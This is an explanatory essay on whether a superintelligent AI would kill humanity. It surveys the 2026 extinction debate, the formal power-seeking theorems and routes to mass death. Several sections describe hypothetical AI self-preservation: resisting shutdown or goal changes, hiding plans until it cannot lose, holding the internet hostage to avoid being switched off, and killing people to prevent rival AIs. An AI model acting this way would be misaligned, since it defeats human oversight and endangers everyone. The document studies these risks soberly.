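# Would a superintelligent AI seek human extinction, or lesser harms such as bank raids and power-grid attacks?

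## The claim that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and the smaller harms set against it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Nobody has built one. Worry about what it would do to people is older than the AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control. The claim that a superintelligence would kill every human being has recently spread from specialist writing to newspapers and the US Congress. Other warnings concern smaller, more familiar harms, such as power cuts, frozen banks and broken supply chains. Several of the best-known researchers give both kinds of warning, although people often present them as rival forecasts.

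### The debate in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Klare (2026) recounts in *How AI Could Kill Us All*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, while President Trump called the talk of danger a hoax.

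Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, goes further than Hubinger. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he writes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. He means this literally, and spoke of "the last human drawing the last breath" in an interview for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

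In the week of Coxon's resignation, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, told the New York Post that AI systems could attack the electricity grid, transport networks and financial markets. Vesti.bg in Bulgaria and 24sata's *Scenarij sudnjeg dana* in Croatia carried the remark in translation. Russell presented these attacks as the lucky case, though out of context the remark reads like a sober alternative to extinction. In his scenario, the attacks kill thousands, humans step in and stop the system, and governments shut the industry down as they might after a second Chernobyl. He said the head of a leading AI company had described this to him as the best scenario. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, reports hearing much the same from Russell. The unnamed executive expected no government to act before a disaster on that scale,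 and thought the alternative was a bigger, irreversible one.

Russell also takes extinction seriously. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares humans trying to foresee the danger with chimpanzees trying to understand nuclear weapons.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom the press calls the godfather of AI, also warns of both extinction and smaller harms. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned of an AI-enabled attack that causes a major brownout (a drop in voltage across a grid) and, separately, of an incident that stops the financial system for a week. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he thinks such a catastrophe is only a matter of time. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*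 (2026) notes that he has also put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, while conceding that anyone who gives such a number is guessing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a third warning of a smaller harm. He said in September that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do billions of dollars of damage. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times, describes what that could involve. AI agents could break into electrical grids, water systems and financial institutions, causing chaos and some deaths, but humanity would survive. Some experts quoted in the article find even the botnet far-fetched.

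Sceptics object on different grounds. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the extinction arguments are "sci-fi" and help the laboratories recruit. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Her demand is fair, and the extinction claim as a whole meets it poorly because no one would survive to confirm it. But people can test parts of the claim, such as which goals a training method produces or whether a system resists being switched off.

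Business Today reports that a contributor to MIT Technology Review sees no realistic path from current AI capabilities to everyone's death, while a colleague there is more cautious. The first contributor's view is compatible with Soares's claim, which is about systems that do not exist yet.

The warnings also differ in who or what causes the harm, a distinction that public debate tends to overlook. In the extinction claim, the AI acts on its own goals. Many of the warnings about grids and banks require only a human attacker with a capable tool, or a stupid mistake. In the New York Post's interviews, for example, the author Gary Rivlin worried that a system could drain a city's water because it lacked common sense. Evidence that criminals can use AI to break into a utility is therefore of very little use in judging whether a superintelligence would want anyone dead.

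### What the words mean

Newspapers often use "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws a useful distinction between them. It describes an artificial general intelligence as doing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice.

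Saying that such a system "wants" a result is shorthand for saying that it reliably picks actions that bring that result about, whatever does or doesn't go on inside it. A final goal is a result it pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI that has to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Making paperclips is its final goal, while building factories and staying switched on are instrumental goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, especially surviving and acquiring resources.

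A system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers intended. The term includes fairly harmless cases, such as a chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted candour.

Takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans without their agreement. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they die. A takeover is one way this could happen, but people could also hand over power in small steps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, gave the New York Post the example of armies that delegate one decision after another to AI models until the models control more of a country's forces than its people do. Extinction means the death of every human. Killing 99% of the world's population would not be extinction, because more than 80 million people would still be alive.

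### Necessary, default or possible

"AI will kill everyone" can mean at least three things, which need very different evidence. To state them precisely, let g be a final goal and p(g) the probability that a superintelligence built by present methods, with no special effort at safety, ends up with that goal. Let E(g) be the probability that everyone dies if it has that goal.

- Extinction is necessary if E(g) = 1 for every goal g.
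- Extinction is the default if p(g) × E(g), added up over all goals, comes to more than one half.
- Extinction is possible if p(g) × E(g) is above zero for at least one goal, and in practice large enough to matter.

One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligent AI would necessarily kill everyone. A superintelligence could, without contradiction, have the final goal that humans go on living as they choose, so superintelligence alone does not entail extinction. The claim also fails if it is limited to misaligned systems. Developers who wanted an obedient assistant could instead end up training a misaligned system that ignores their orders and keeps every human alive in permanent, comfortable custody.

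These examples barely weaken the default claim. If the chance of getting the human-preserving goal is one in a thousand, the sum above can still be as high as 0.999. To lower it, a critic has to show that training is likely to produce goals compatible with human survival, or that systems with other goals would usually leave people alive. Russell, in Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, thinks that humans and such systems might coexist if developers work out how to design safety in from the beginning. That possibility is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligent AI must kill everyone, but it gives no reason to expect that a system built without that work would leave people alive.

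The counterexamples also don't refute the claim that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. To refute it, a critic would need to show that no goal and no route leads to extinction, which is as sweeping as the claim that a superintelligent AI must kill everyone.

The title of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes extinction sound certain. Soares's own claim is about the default outcome, which he describes as "most likely" under current techniques. In IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, he also argues that catastrophe is not inevitable and calls on governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems. A single example of a friendly superintelligence would therefore disprove the title without refuting his argument.

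Soares says a slightly weaker version of his view is that a rush to superintelligence carries "at least a 10% chance" of extinction. That version is much weaker, since someone who puts the chance at exactly 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as extinction, though they may still find the risk intolerable.

Forecasts with a date also depend on the chance that superintelligence is built by then. If it had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 60% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived, extinction would be the default in the sense used here, but the chance of extinction within the decade would be only 30%. Hubinger's "over 10%" could therefore be true whether or not extinction is the default.

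### A scale of outcomes

"Doom" is hard to measure because people define it differently. Axios points out that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction and severe disempowerment together, so its results don't show how many of them expect anyone to die. It helps to distinguish five outcomes.

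| Outcome | Who dies | Who holds power afterwards | An example from the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Few or none | Humans | Amodei's botnet, with billions of dollars of damage |
| Mass death | Thousands to billions | Humans, if their institutions hold | Russell's "Chernobyl-scale" attack on a grid or a financial system |
| Disempowerment | Anyone from nobody to nearly everybody | AI systems | Aguirre's armies run by AI models |
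| Extinction | Everybody | AI systems, or nothing at all | Soares's last human |
| Survival in conditions worse than death | Perhaps nobody | AI systems, or humans who command them | Captivity or suffering with no end and no way out |

The rows can't be ranked on a single scale because they mix two measures, how many people die and who is in charge afterward. A plague could kill billions but leave the survivors governing themselves, and a takeover could end everyone's freedom without killing anyone. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happens. Readers who classed this as a prediction of extinction misread him, because he predicts loss of control and treats mass death as something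 that may come with it.

Even a single row can cover harms of very different sizes. For comparison, Gilman reports Russell's figures of about 4,000 deaths and a trillion dollars for Chernobyl, and 20 million deaths and 16 trillion dollars for COVID-19. An attack that froze a country's payments for weeks might begin as disruption but lead to mass death as hospitals and medicine deliveries stopped.

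The last row got little attention in the autumn's arguments, and Axios's list of the meanings of doom omits it. It belongs on the scale because a person can reject the claim that AI would kill everyone and still end up predicting this outcome. The system that keeps all humans in custody is a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent AI would necessarily kill everyone, but whether its captives are better off than the dead depends on how it treats them.

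### Three questions under the dispute

The two sides mostly agree about what would be bad. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models to break down the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, sorting each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes or a value. They paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The disagreement came mainly from beliefs about causes and from forecasts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The finding fits the dispute of autumn 2026 well, though one podcast's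 guests are hardly a fair sample and the method captures only the reasons people give in public.

Here, those causes and forecasts concern the system's goals, its abilities, and the order in which it would act.

IBTimes UK says some extinction scenarios assume, without proof, that future systems will have goals that conflict with human interests and that they will outwit humans. These assumptions match the first two questions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, questions the second. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* he argues that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power, since anyone who wants to cover the planet in factories will face planning law, courts and protesters. His objection is strong against a system that has to ask permission but much weaker against one that has already taken over, so it cannot settle the matter without an account of how a takeover would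 happen.

The order in which the harms would occur gets less discussion than the other two questions, but it determines how the smaller harms relate to the large one. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Russell describes AI systems first doing something harmful, such as shutting down American air traffic control for several weeks. People lose patience and try to switch the systems off, and the systems respond by taking over the internet. Removing them would then mean shutting down the internet, which would destroy tens of trillions of dollars in value and perhaps kill millions of people. Here the smaller harm comes first, and the threat of a larger one protects the systems afterwards. A system that expected people to react this way might instead do nothing visible until it could no longer lose. If so, a decade without visible harm would be poor evidence of safety, and a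 blackout might even be good news, which is roughly what Russell's unnamed executive believed.

The main positions, each in a sentence:

- Soares and Yudkowsky hold that extinction is the default result of building a superintelligence by present methods.
- Hubinger and Hinton put the chance of extinction at one in ten or higher.
- Christiano expects permanent loss of control unless alignment improves, and thinks that most people could die as a result.
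- Russell sees a range that runs from attacks on infrastructure to extinction, with coexistence still open to developers who design for safety from the start.
- Some writers accept that a misaligned superintelligence could take over and expect it to spare humans, because sparing them would cost it little or trading with them would pay.
- Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, treats extinction as conceivable and physically much harder to bring about than its prophets suppose.
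- LeCun considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and manageable through gradual development and countermeasures.
- Walsh, in the ranking that The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises, thinks the likeliest road to ruin is humanity turning on itself, with AI speeding up job losses, misinformation and political division.
- Khlaaf says that the extinction claim needs a form in which somebody could prove it wrong.

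## Why an AI with almost any goal might seek power and resources

Nobody knows what final goals a superintelligence would have, but if instrumental convergence holds, people could still predict some of what it would do. Stephen Omohundro argued for the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Computer scientists and philosophers have since tried to prove it, but their results are much narrower than the popular argument requires.

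### From a goal to the off switch

Omohundro began with a robot that plays chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, all for the sake of chess. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The agent has a final goal and picks whichever actions best serve it.
2. It can serve the goal better while it is running. In Stuart Russell's version, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.
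3. It can serve the goal better if the goal stays the same. If someone rewrote a paperclip-maker so that it wanted fewer paperclips, the world would probably end up with fewer, so its present goal gives it a reason to block the rewrite.
4. Money, energy, computing power, information and better reasoning help with nearly anything.
5. Humans own most of the resources and hold the off switch, so they are in the way.

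Bostrom applied this even to a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In a passage quoted in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, he wrote that such a system would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. Humans might be threats, and they are made of matter the system could use. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also holds that intelligence and final goals are independent of each other. If he is right, a system would not become kinder by becoming more intelligent. He concluded that catastrophe might be the default outcome, though Gallow points out that he hedged this conclusion and never set out the full argument.

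The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that humans want to dominate each other because evolution made their ancestors compete, and that a machine without that history can be intelligent without the urge. But none of the five steps depends on an evolved urge. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

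The objection is stronger against step 1. Gallow asks why a system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that intelligence may not require goals, but expects companies to build systems with goals anyway, because a machine that can carry out a complex plan by itself can replace paid workers. That seems the better guess about the industry, and it means the goals would come from how engineers build the systems.

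### A fork with four endings

Suppose an agent must choose between two roads. The first lets it choose later among three permanent end states, A, B and C. The second leads only to a fourth, D, which might be the state in which somebody has switched the agent off. Suppose also that the agent cares only about which end state it reaches, and that each of the 24 ways of ranking the four is equally likely. D ranks first in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent takes the first road. So 75% of random goals favour the road that keeps more options open, although none of them involves valuing options for their own sake. If the first road leads to k end states and the second to m different ones, the share of goals favouring the first is k/(k + m).

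*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of counting into theorems. It uses models called Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The chance of moving to any given state depends only on the agent's current state and the action it takes next. A goal is any assignment of rewards to states. The theorems assume that the agent optimises perfectly and knows which state it is in.

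They do not have to assume that every goal is equally likely. They take any one goal, list every way of swapping its rewards among the states, and let the resulting goals vote. An action "tends to" be optimal if, whichever goal they start from, at least as many of the swapped versions favour it over its rival as favour the rival over it. For the fork, some of the votes come out like this:

| How the agent values the four end states | Possible assignments | Favour three doors | Favour one door | Indifferent |
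|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four differ | 24 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| One is good, three are worthless | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two are good, two are worthless | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Three are good, one is worthless | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In every row, at least as many goals favor the road with three doors as favor the other road. But in the bottom row, only one goal favors it and the other three are indifferent, so "tends to" can describe a preference held by just one goal in four.

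The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose an agent has two choices, and the long-run outcomes it could reach after the first include a relabelled copy of those it could reach after the second. Suppose also that neither set overlaps with the outcomes it could reach through other choices. Then agents tend to make the first choice. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so shutting down usually leaves only one long-run outcome. In the video game Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those that have nothing to do with the game's score.

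Turner and colleagues also define power, as an agent's average ability to get whatever it might turn out to want. The definition uses the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent values a gain next period relative to the same gain now:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the best total reward the agent can get from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is its reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible goals. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hall with three doors has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the highest of three random rewards, and the hall with one door has a power of 1/2.

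Optimal agents do not always tend to go where power is greatest. In one small environment in the paper, the more powerful state scores 3/4 for power and the alternative scores 2/3, yet the alternative is the better choice for two-thirds of random goals, because going via the more powerful state would be a detour.

Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that real ones seldom see the full state of the world. They say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, which is the claim that people afraid of extinction care about most.

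### Shuffled goals and trained goals

Swapping rewards at random is a reasonable way to represent total ignorance about an agent's goals, but nobody trains an AI that way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of meeting an old lady at a street crossing. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the values would make him prefer a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

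This is a good objection to reading the 75% as a probability about real machines. Turner and colleagues partly concede it. They note that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that give no incentive for bad kinds of power-seeking. Tarsney replies more fully that the theorems describe what an agent tends to do if nobody succeeds in giving it other tendencies, and the worry is that developers can't be very confident they have succeeded before they release it. He doesn't claim to know how hard alignment will be, but he notes that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

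Thorstad thinks language models give grounds for optimism. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as a machine does in a well-known story by Russell. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This makes it less plausible that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what its makers meant, which is an old fear. But it is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, because a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it. A system with bad intentions would give the same answer, and Thorstad himself says that a machine bent on disempowering humanity would hardly announce its plans.

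Thorstad's other objection is to how the theorem counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with a large closed network of states called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep. Dreamland has more end states than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most goals favour going there and staying. In the fork, dividing D into ten slightly different kinds of sleep changes the odds from three in four for the wide road to ten in thirteen against it. Either this is a very easy way to make dangerous machines harmless, or sensible agents don't value ten kinds of sleep as ten separate outcomes. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, and most readers should be too, but it means that the theorem depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states.

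Tarsney's version of the argument largely avoids this problem. Instead of counting end states, he compares what an agent could achieve from each position, including every gamble open to it. One position gives more power than another if it offers everything the other does and something more. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result its destruction would have brought, and it can also do other things. For any expected-utility maximiser (an agent that picks the option whose outcomes it values most on average), the larger set of options is never worse and may be better. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as having more money roughly might, then every such agent with any preferences at all strictly prefers it and will give something up or run some risk to get it.

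This is the soundest form of the claim, and it describes what an agent prefers when it can gain power by giving up little or nothing. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

### Having power and going after it

Gallow argues that even if resources would be valuable for almost any agent to have, Bostrom is wrong to infer that pursuing them is rational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

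Some people answer that these drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is already making assumptions about its desires. He is partly right, because an agent might dislike the means themselves, and more intelligence wouldn't change that. But greater ability does reduce the chance of failure and the time taken, whatever the agent wants, and those were his two reasons for not pursuing a fortune.

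Gallow's formal results support Bostrom less than Turner's do. Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and lets it care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. For example, a machine that calculates pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to dismantle humanity. With desires like these, surviving and doing nothing is no longer equivalent to being destroyed, so the options no longer nest as they do in Tarsney's argument. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either.

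He does find that random agents lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards choices that give them more choices later. They lean away from chance because an uncertain act's value averages over its possible outcomes and usually falls near the middle, while a predictable act can be very good or very bad and so is more often the best option. The leanings are mild, and in one example with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. The leanings also don't fully match Bostrom's list, because a system that made itself more intelligent might be less able to predict its own later choices.

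Tarsney would answer that if we know nothing about an agent's tastes, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so agents that care about power either way may still choose it more often than not. He leaves the full analysis to another paper. For now, the best-supported part of instrumental convergence is the preference for having more choices later, which appears in both Gallow's and Turner's models.

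The claim that an AI would preserve its goals is more contested than Gallow's result suggests. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In unusual cases, changing a goal is even the best way to achieve it. For example, Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible, where each press makes it want to press the other one. Sharadin (2024) challenges the instrumental convergence thesis by asking what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. He argues that neither of the accounts he considers supports the thesis's frightening conclusion.

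### How much power is enough

Thorstad separates three claims conflated under the word "convergence": that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. His example is that most people want some money, but very few rob banks and even fewer try to rule the world. He grants that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law, so he doesn't rob banks. A theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish the third claim either. Avoiding shutdown helps explain why humans might fail to stop an AI that already wants to disempower humanity, but not why the AI wants to do so.

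Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, showing that no general ranking of power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that sees three outcomes as good and one as bad takes the first option, because its chance of a good outcome is then 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that sees only one outcome as good takes the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is then 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal, but the argument that AIs would seek power was supposed to work without knowing the goal.

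Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome doesn't need to choose between kinds of influence. Tarsney thinks such power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it. The prediction is therefore weakest for an AI with many rivals and strongest for one with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Today's systems could not keep power if they took it, so evidence that they rarely try would teach us little about how an AI with that chance would behave.

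### Small, short and easily satisfied goals

Gallow shows that a perfectly rational agent may have no use for advanced technology or hoarded resources. The example is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Acquiring technology or resources would only delay the milk. The goal is bounded, because one quart is enough, and short-term.

An agent has less reason to seek options when it cares less about the future. Suppose the agent at the fork values the halls as well as the end states, with each value drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1. If its discount factor is 0, only the next step counts, so each road is better for half of goals. At a discount factor of 1/2, all its future time in the end state counts as much as one step in the hall, and the road with three doors is better for 67.5% of goals. That share approaches 75% as the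 discount factor approaches 1.

The result can reverse for agents that are easy to satisfy. In the table, three-quarters of the agents that like three of the four end states are indifferent between the roads. If the wide road has even a slight disadvantage, these agents take the narrow one. An easily satisfied machine has little to gain from world domination if it expects to be satisfied without it.

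In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that only goals that reach far into the future give an agent a reason to remake the world, and that for many goals, such as having a good romance, taking over the universe is an absurdly bad plan. She also doubted that useful AI systems have to be relentless maximisers, that a small mismatch between their values and human values would be catastrophic, and that intelligence brings as much power as people who make the case for existential risk suppose.

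A bounded goal reduces an AI's incentive to take over but doesn't rule out a takeover. Bostrom argued that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had made a million, so it might go on building better instruments to count them. A designer could tell it to stop at 95% confidence. That removes the reason for endless checking, but the AI could still use drastic means, because seizing a factory might also get it to 95% confidence.

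The main reply to Grace's objection about short-term goals is that developers have a financial incentive to build AIs with longer-term ones. A system that cares only about its next step has no reason to gather power for later use, but it is also not much use for running a company or a research programme. Developers who want agents to finish long projects have to train them to act for the sake of distant results. Those agents may still care about nothing beyond the end of the project, and many could be content to finish and stop. Grace's objection therefore still stands, but how much safety short-term goals provide depends on what developers choose to build.

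### From gathering resources to killing everyone

Joe Carlsmith has set out one of the most careful versions of the whole argument, which Thorstad summarises in six premises. By 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; some misaligned ones will seek power over people; this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity; and that will be a catastrophe. Extinction is not among the premises. Someone who starts from "it seeks resources" and wants to reach "it kills everyone" still has to show several things:

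- The system's goals reach far enough, and take enough to satisfy, that what humans have makes a difference to it.
- It gives human lives too little weight to hold back. A machine that overvalues green tea slightly, in Thorstad's example, is misaligned and harmless.
- Its gain is humanity's loss. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so obliging that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't give way.
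- It has a good enough chance of winning to justify the risk of trying.
- Killing people, or doing something that kills them as a side effect, serves it better than leaving them alive, trading with them or keeping them under control.

Instrumental convergence supports the last premise less than people tend to assume. Turner and colleagues mention a robot in a room with a vase, and suggest that optimal agents tend not to break the vase straight away, because that can't be undone and would leave the robot with fewer options. Extinction can't be undone either. Thorstad reports Gallow's related point that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. Unlike a vase, humans could try to switch the AI off. But if an AI had already removed their ability to do so, keeping its options open would be a reason to keep some of them alive.

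## How an AI takeover could kill people

A superintelligence could kill people without wanting anyone dead. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt describes three ways a takeover could cause mass death. An AI might kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed or last. Its factories and power plants might make Earth unlivable as a by-product. Or training might have given it goals about people that it satisfies by killing or altering people. An argument for one of these often gives little support to the others, and each would need some further condition to turn mass death into extinction.

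### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the most likely result of a rush to smarter-than-human AI is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity as a by-product. They make this claim in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online companion to their 2025 book.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, gives the reasoning at more length in MIRI's *The Problem*:

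1. A superintelligence will act as if it has goals, because it couldn't finish long, difficult projects otherwise.
2. Developers don't write those goals. They grow a network and adjust it until its behaviour looks right, which tends to produce a stand-in for the goal they had in mind. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until somebody invented junk food.
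3. Developers can't fix the goals by trial and error, because the test that matters comes when the system first has a real chance to take over. Nobody gets to learn from failing it.
4. Living humans aren't the best means to almost any goal. The book's *Resources for Chapter 5* makes this one of its two central points. The other is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.
5. The AI therefore puts air, sunlight, water and land to other uses, and people can't stop it.

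MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon. A critical review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without thinking about it. But crabgrass is in no danger of extinction, because builders haven't built everywhere. The comparison supports the book's conclusion only if the AI would use the whole planet, or if it had some other reason to kill people living in the places it didn't use.

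### Killing people to win

One such reason is that people might fight back. Another, which Soares gives in *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might not be able to threaten the AI, but a second superintelligence with different goals could. The AI could watch everyone, or build all its infrastructure to withstand a rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than either, since clever people would keep looking for ways to evade the surveillance.

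This shows that an AI would want to stop people building rivals, but not that it would need to kill them. Building a superintelligence takes a great deal of specialised hardware. MIRI itself wants governments to enforce a ban by tracking that hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. If governments could do that, an AI that had defeated every government presumably could too. A commenter under Soares's post adds that it could assign several superintelligent guards to each living person, using an amount of energy that isn't large compared with what the person's own body uses. Soares's argument is therefore strongest just after a takeover, before the guards exist. Even then, the AI might do better to wreck the chip factories and power stations than to hunt down their owners, although wrecking the power stations would itself kill a great many people.

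The death toll would depend heavily on how strong the AI was. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares under the same post, thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win. It might have no other way to make sure people couldn't endanger it, or it might threaten them to make them back down and then carry out the threat. He thinks human resistance would hardly matter to a very powerful AI. Greenblatt likewise expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people, and says the toll could be anything from almost nobody to most of the world. He adds that an AI might hold back because it needed human allies during the transition.

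Failed takeover attempts could also kill people. Greenblatt argues that if there are many rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic, even if it never took power. Precautions that only delay a takeover might still prevent some of these deaths, so they are worth having even if the AIs are expected to win eventually.

This route would end in extinction only if the killing went on after the survivors had stopped being dangerous. A few thousand people living in the hills without electricity couldn't build a rival, and their grandchildren probably couldn't either. So either the AI's method of killing would have to reach more people than necessary, or the AI would have to think even a very remote threat was worth removing. MIRI expects the second, and thinks an AI that could easily eliminate all its rivals for good would probably do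 so.

That is plausible for an AI that can do it easily. But weak AIs have the strongest reason to kill people and are the least able to kill everybody. The need to win is therefore, on its own, a better reason to expect mass death than extinction.

### Industrial expansion and its heat

An AI with nothing to fear from people might still want the resources they live on. Soares points out that it could burn the biosphere for energy and also collect sunlight. He says, from memory and without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. If he is right, burning the biosphere would give the AI a one-time gain of about ten days' sunlight, which Christiano calls a rounding error.

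Soares also suggests that an AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving the Earth to freeze. Christiano thinks it is much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate first.

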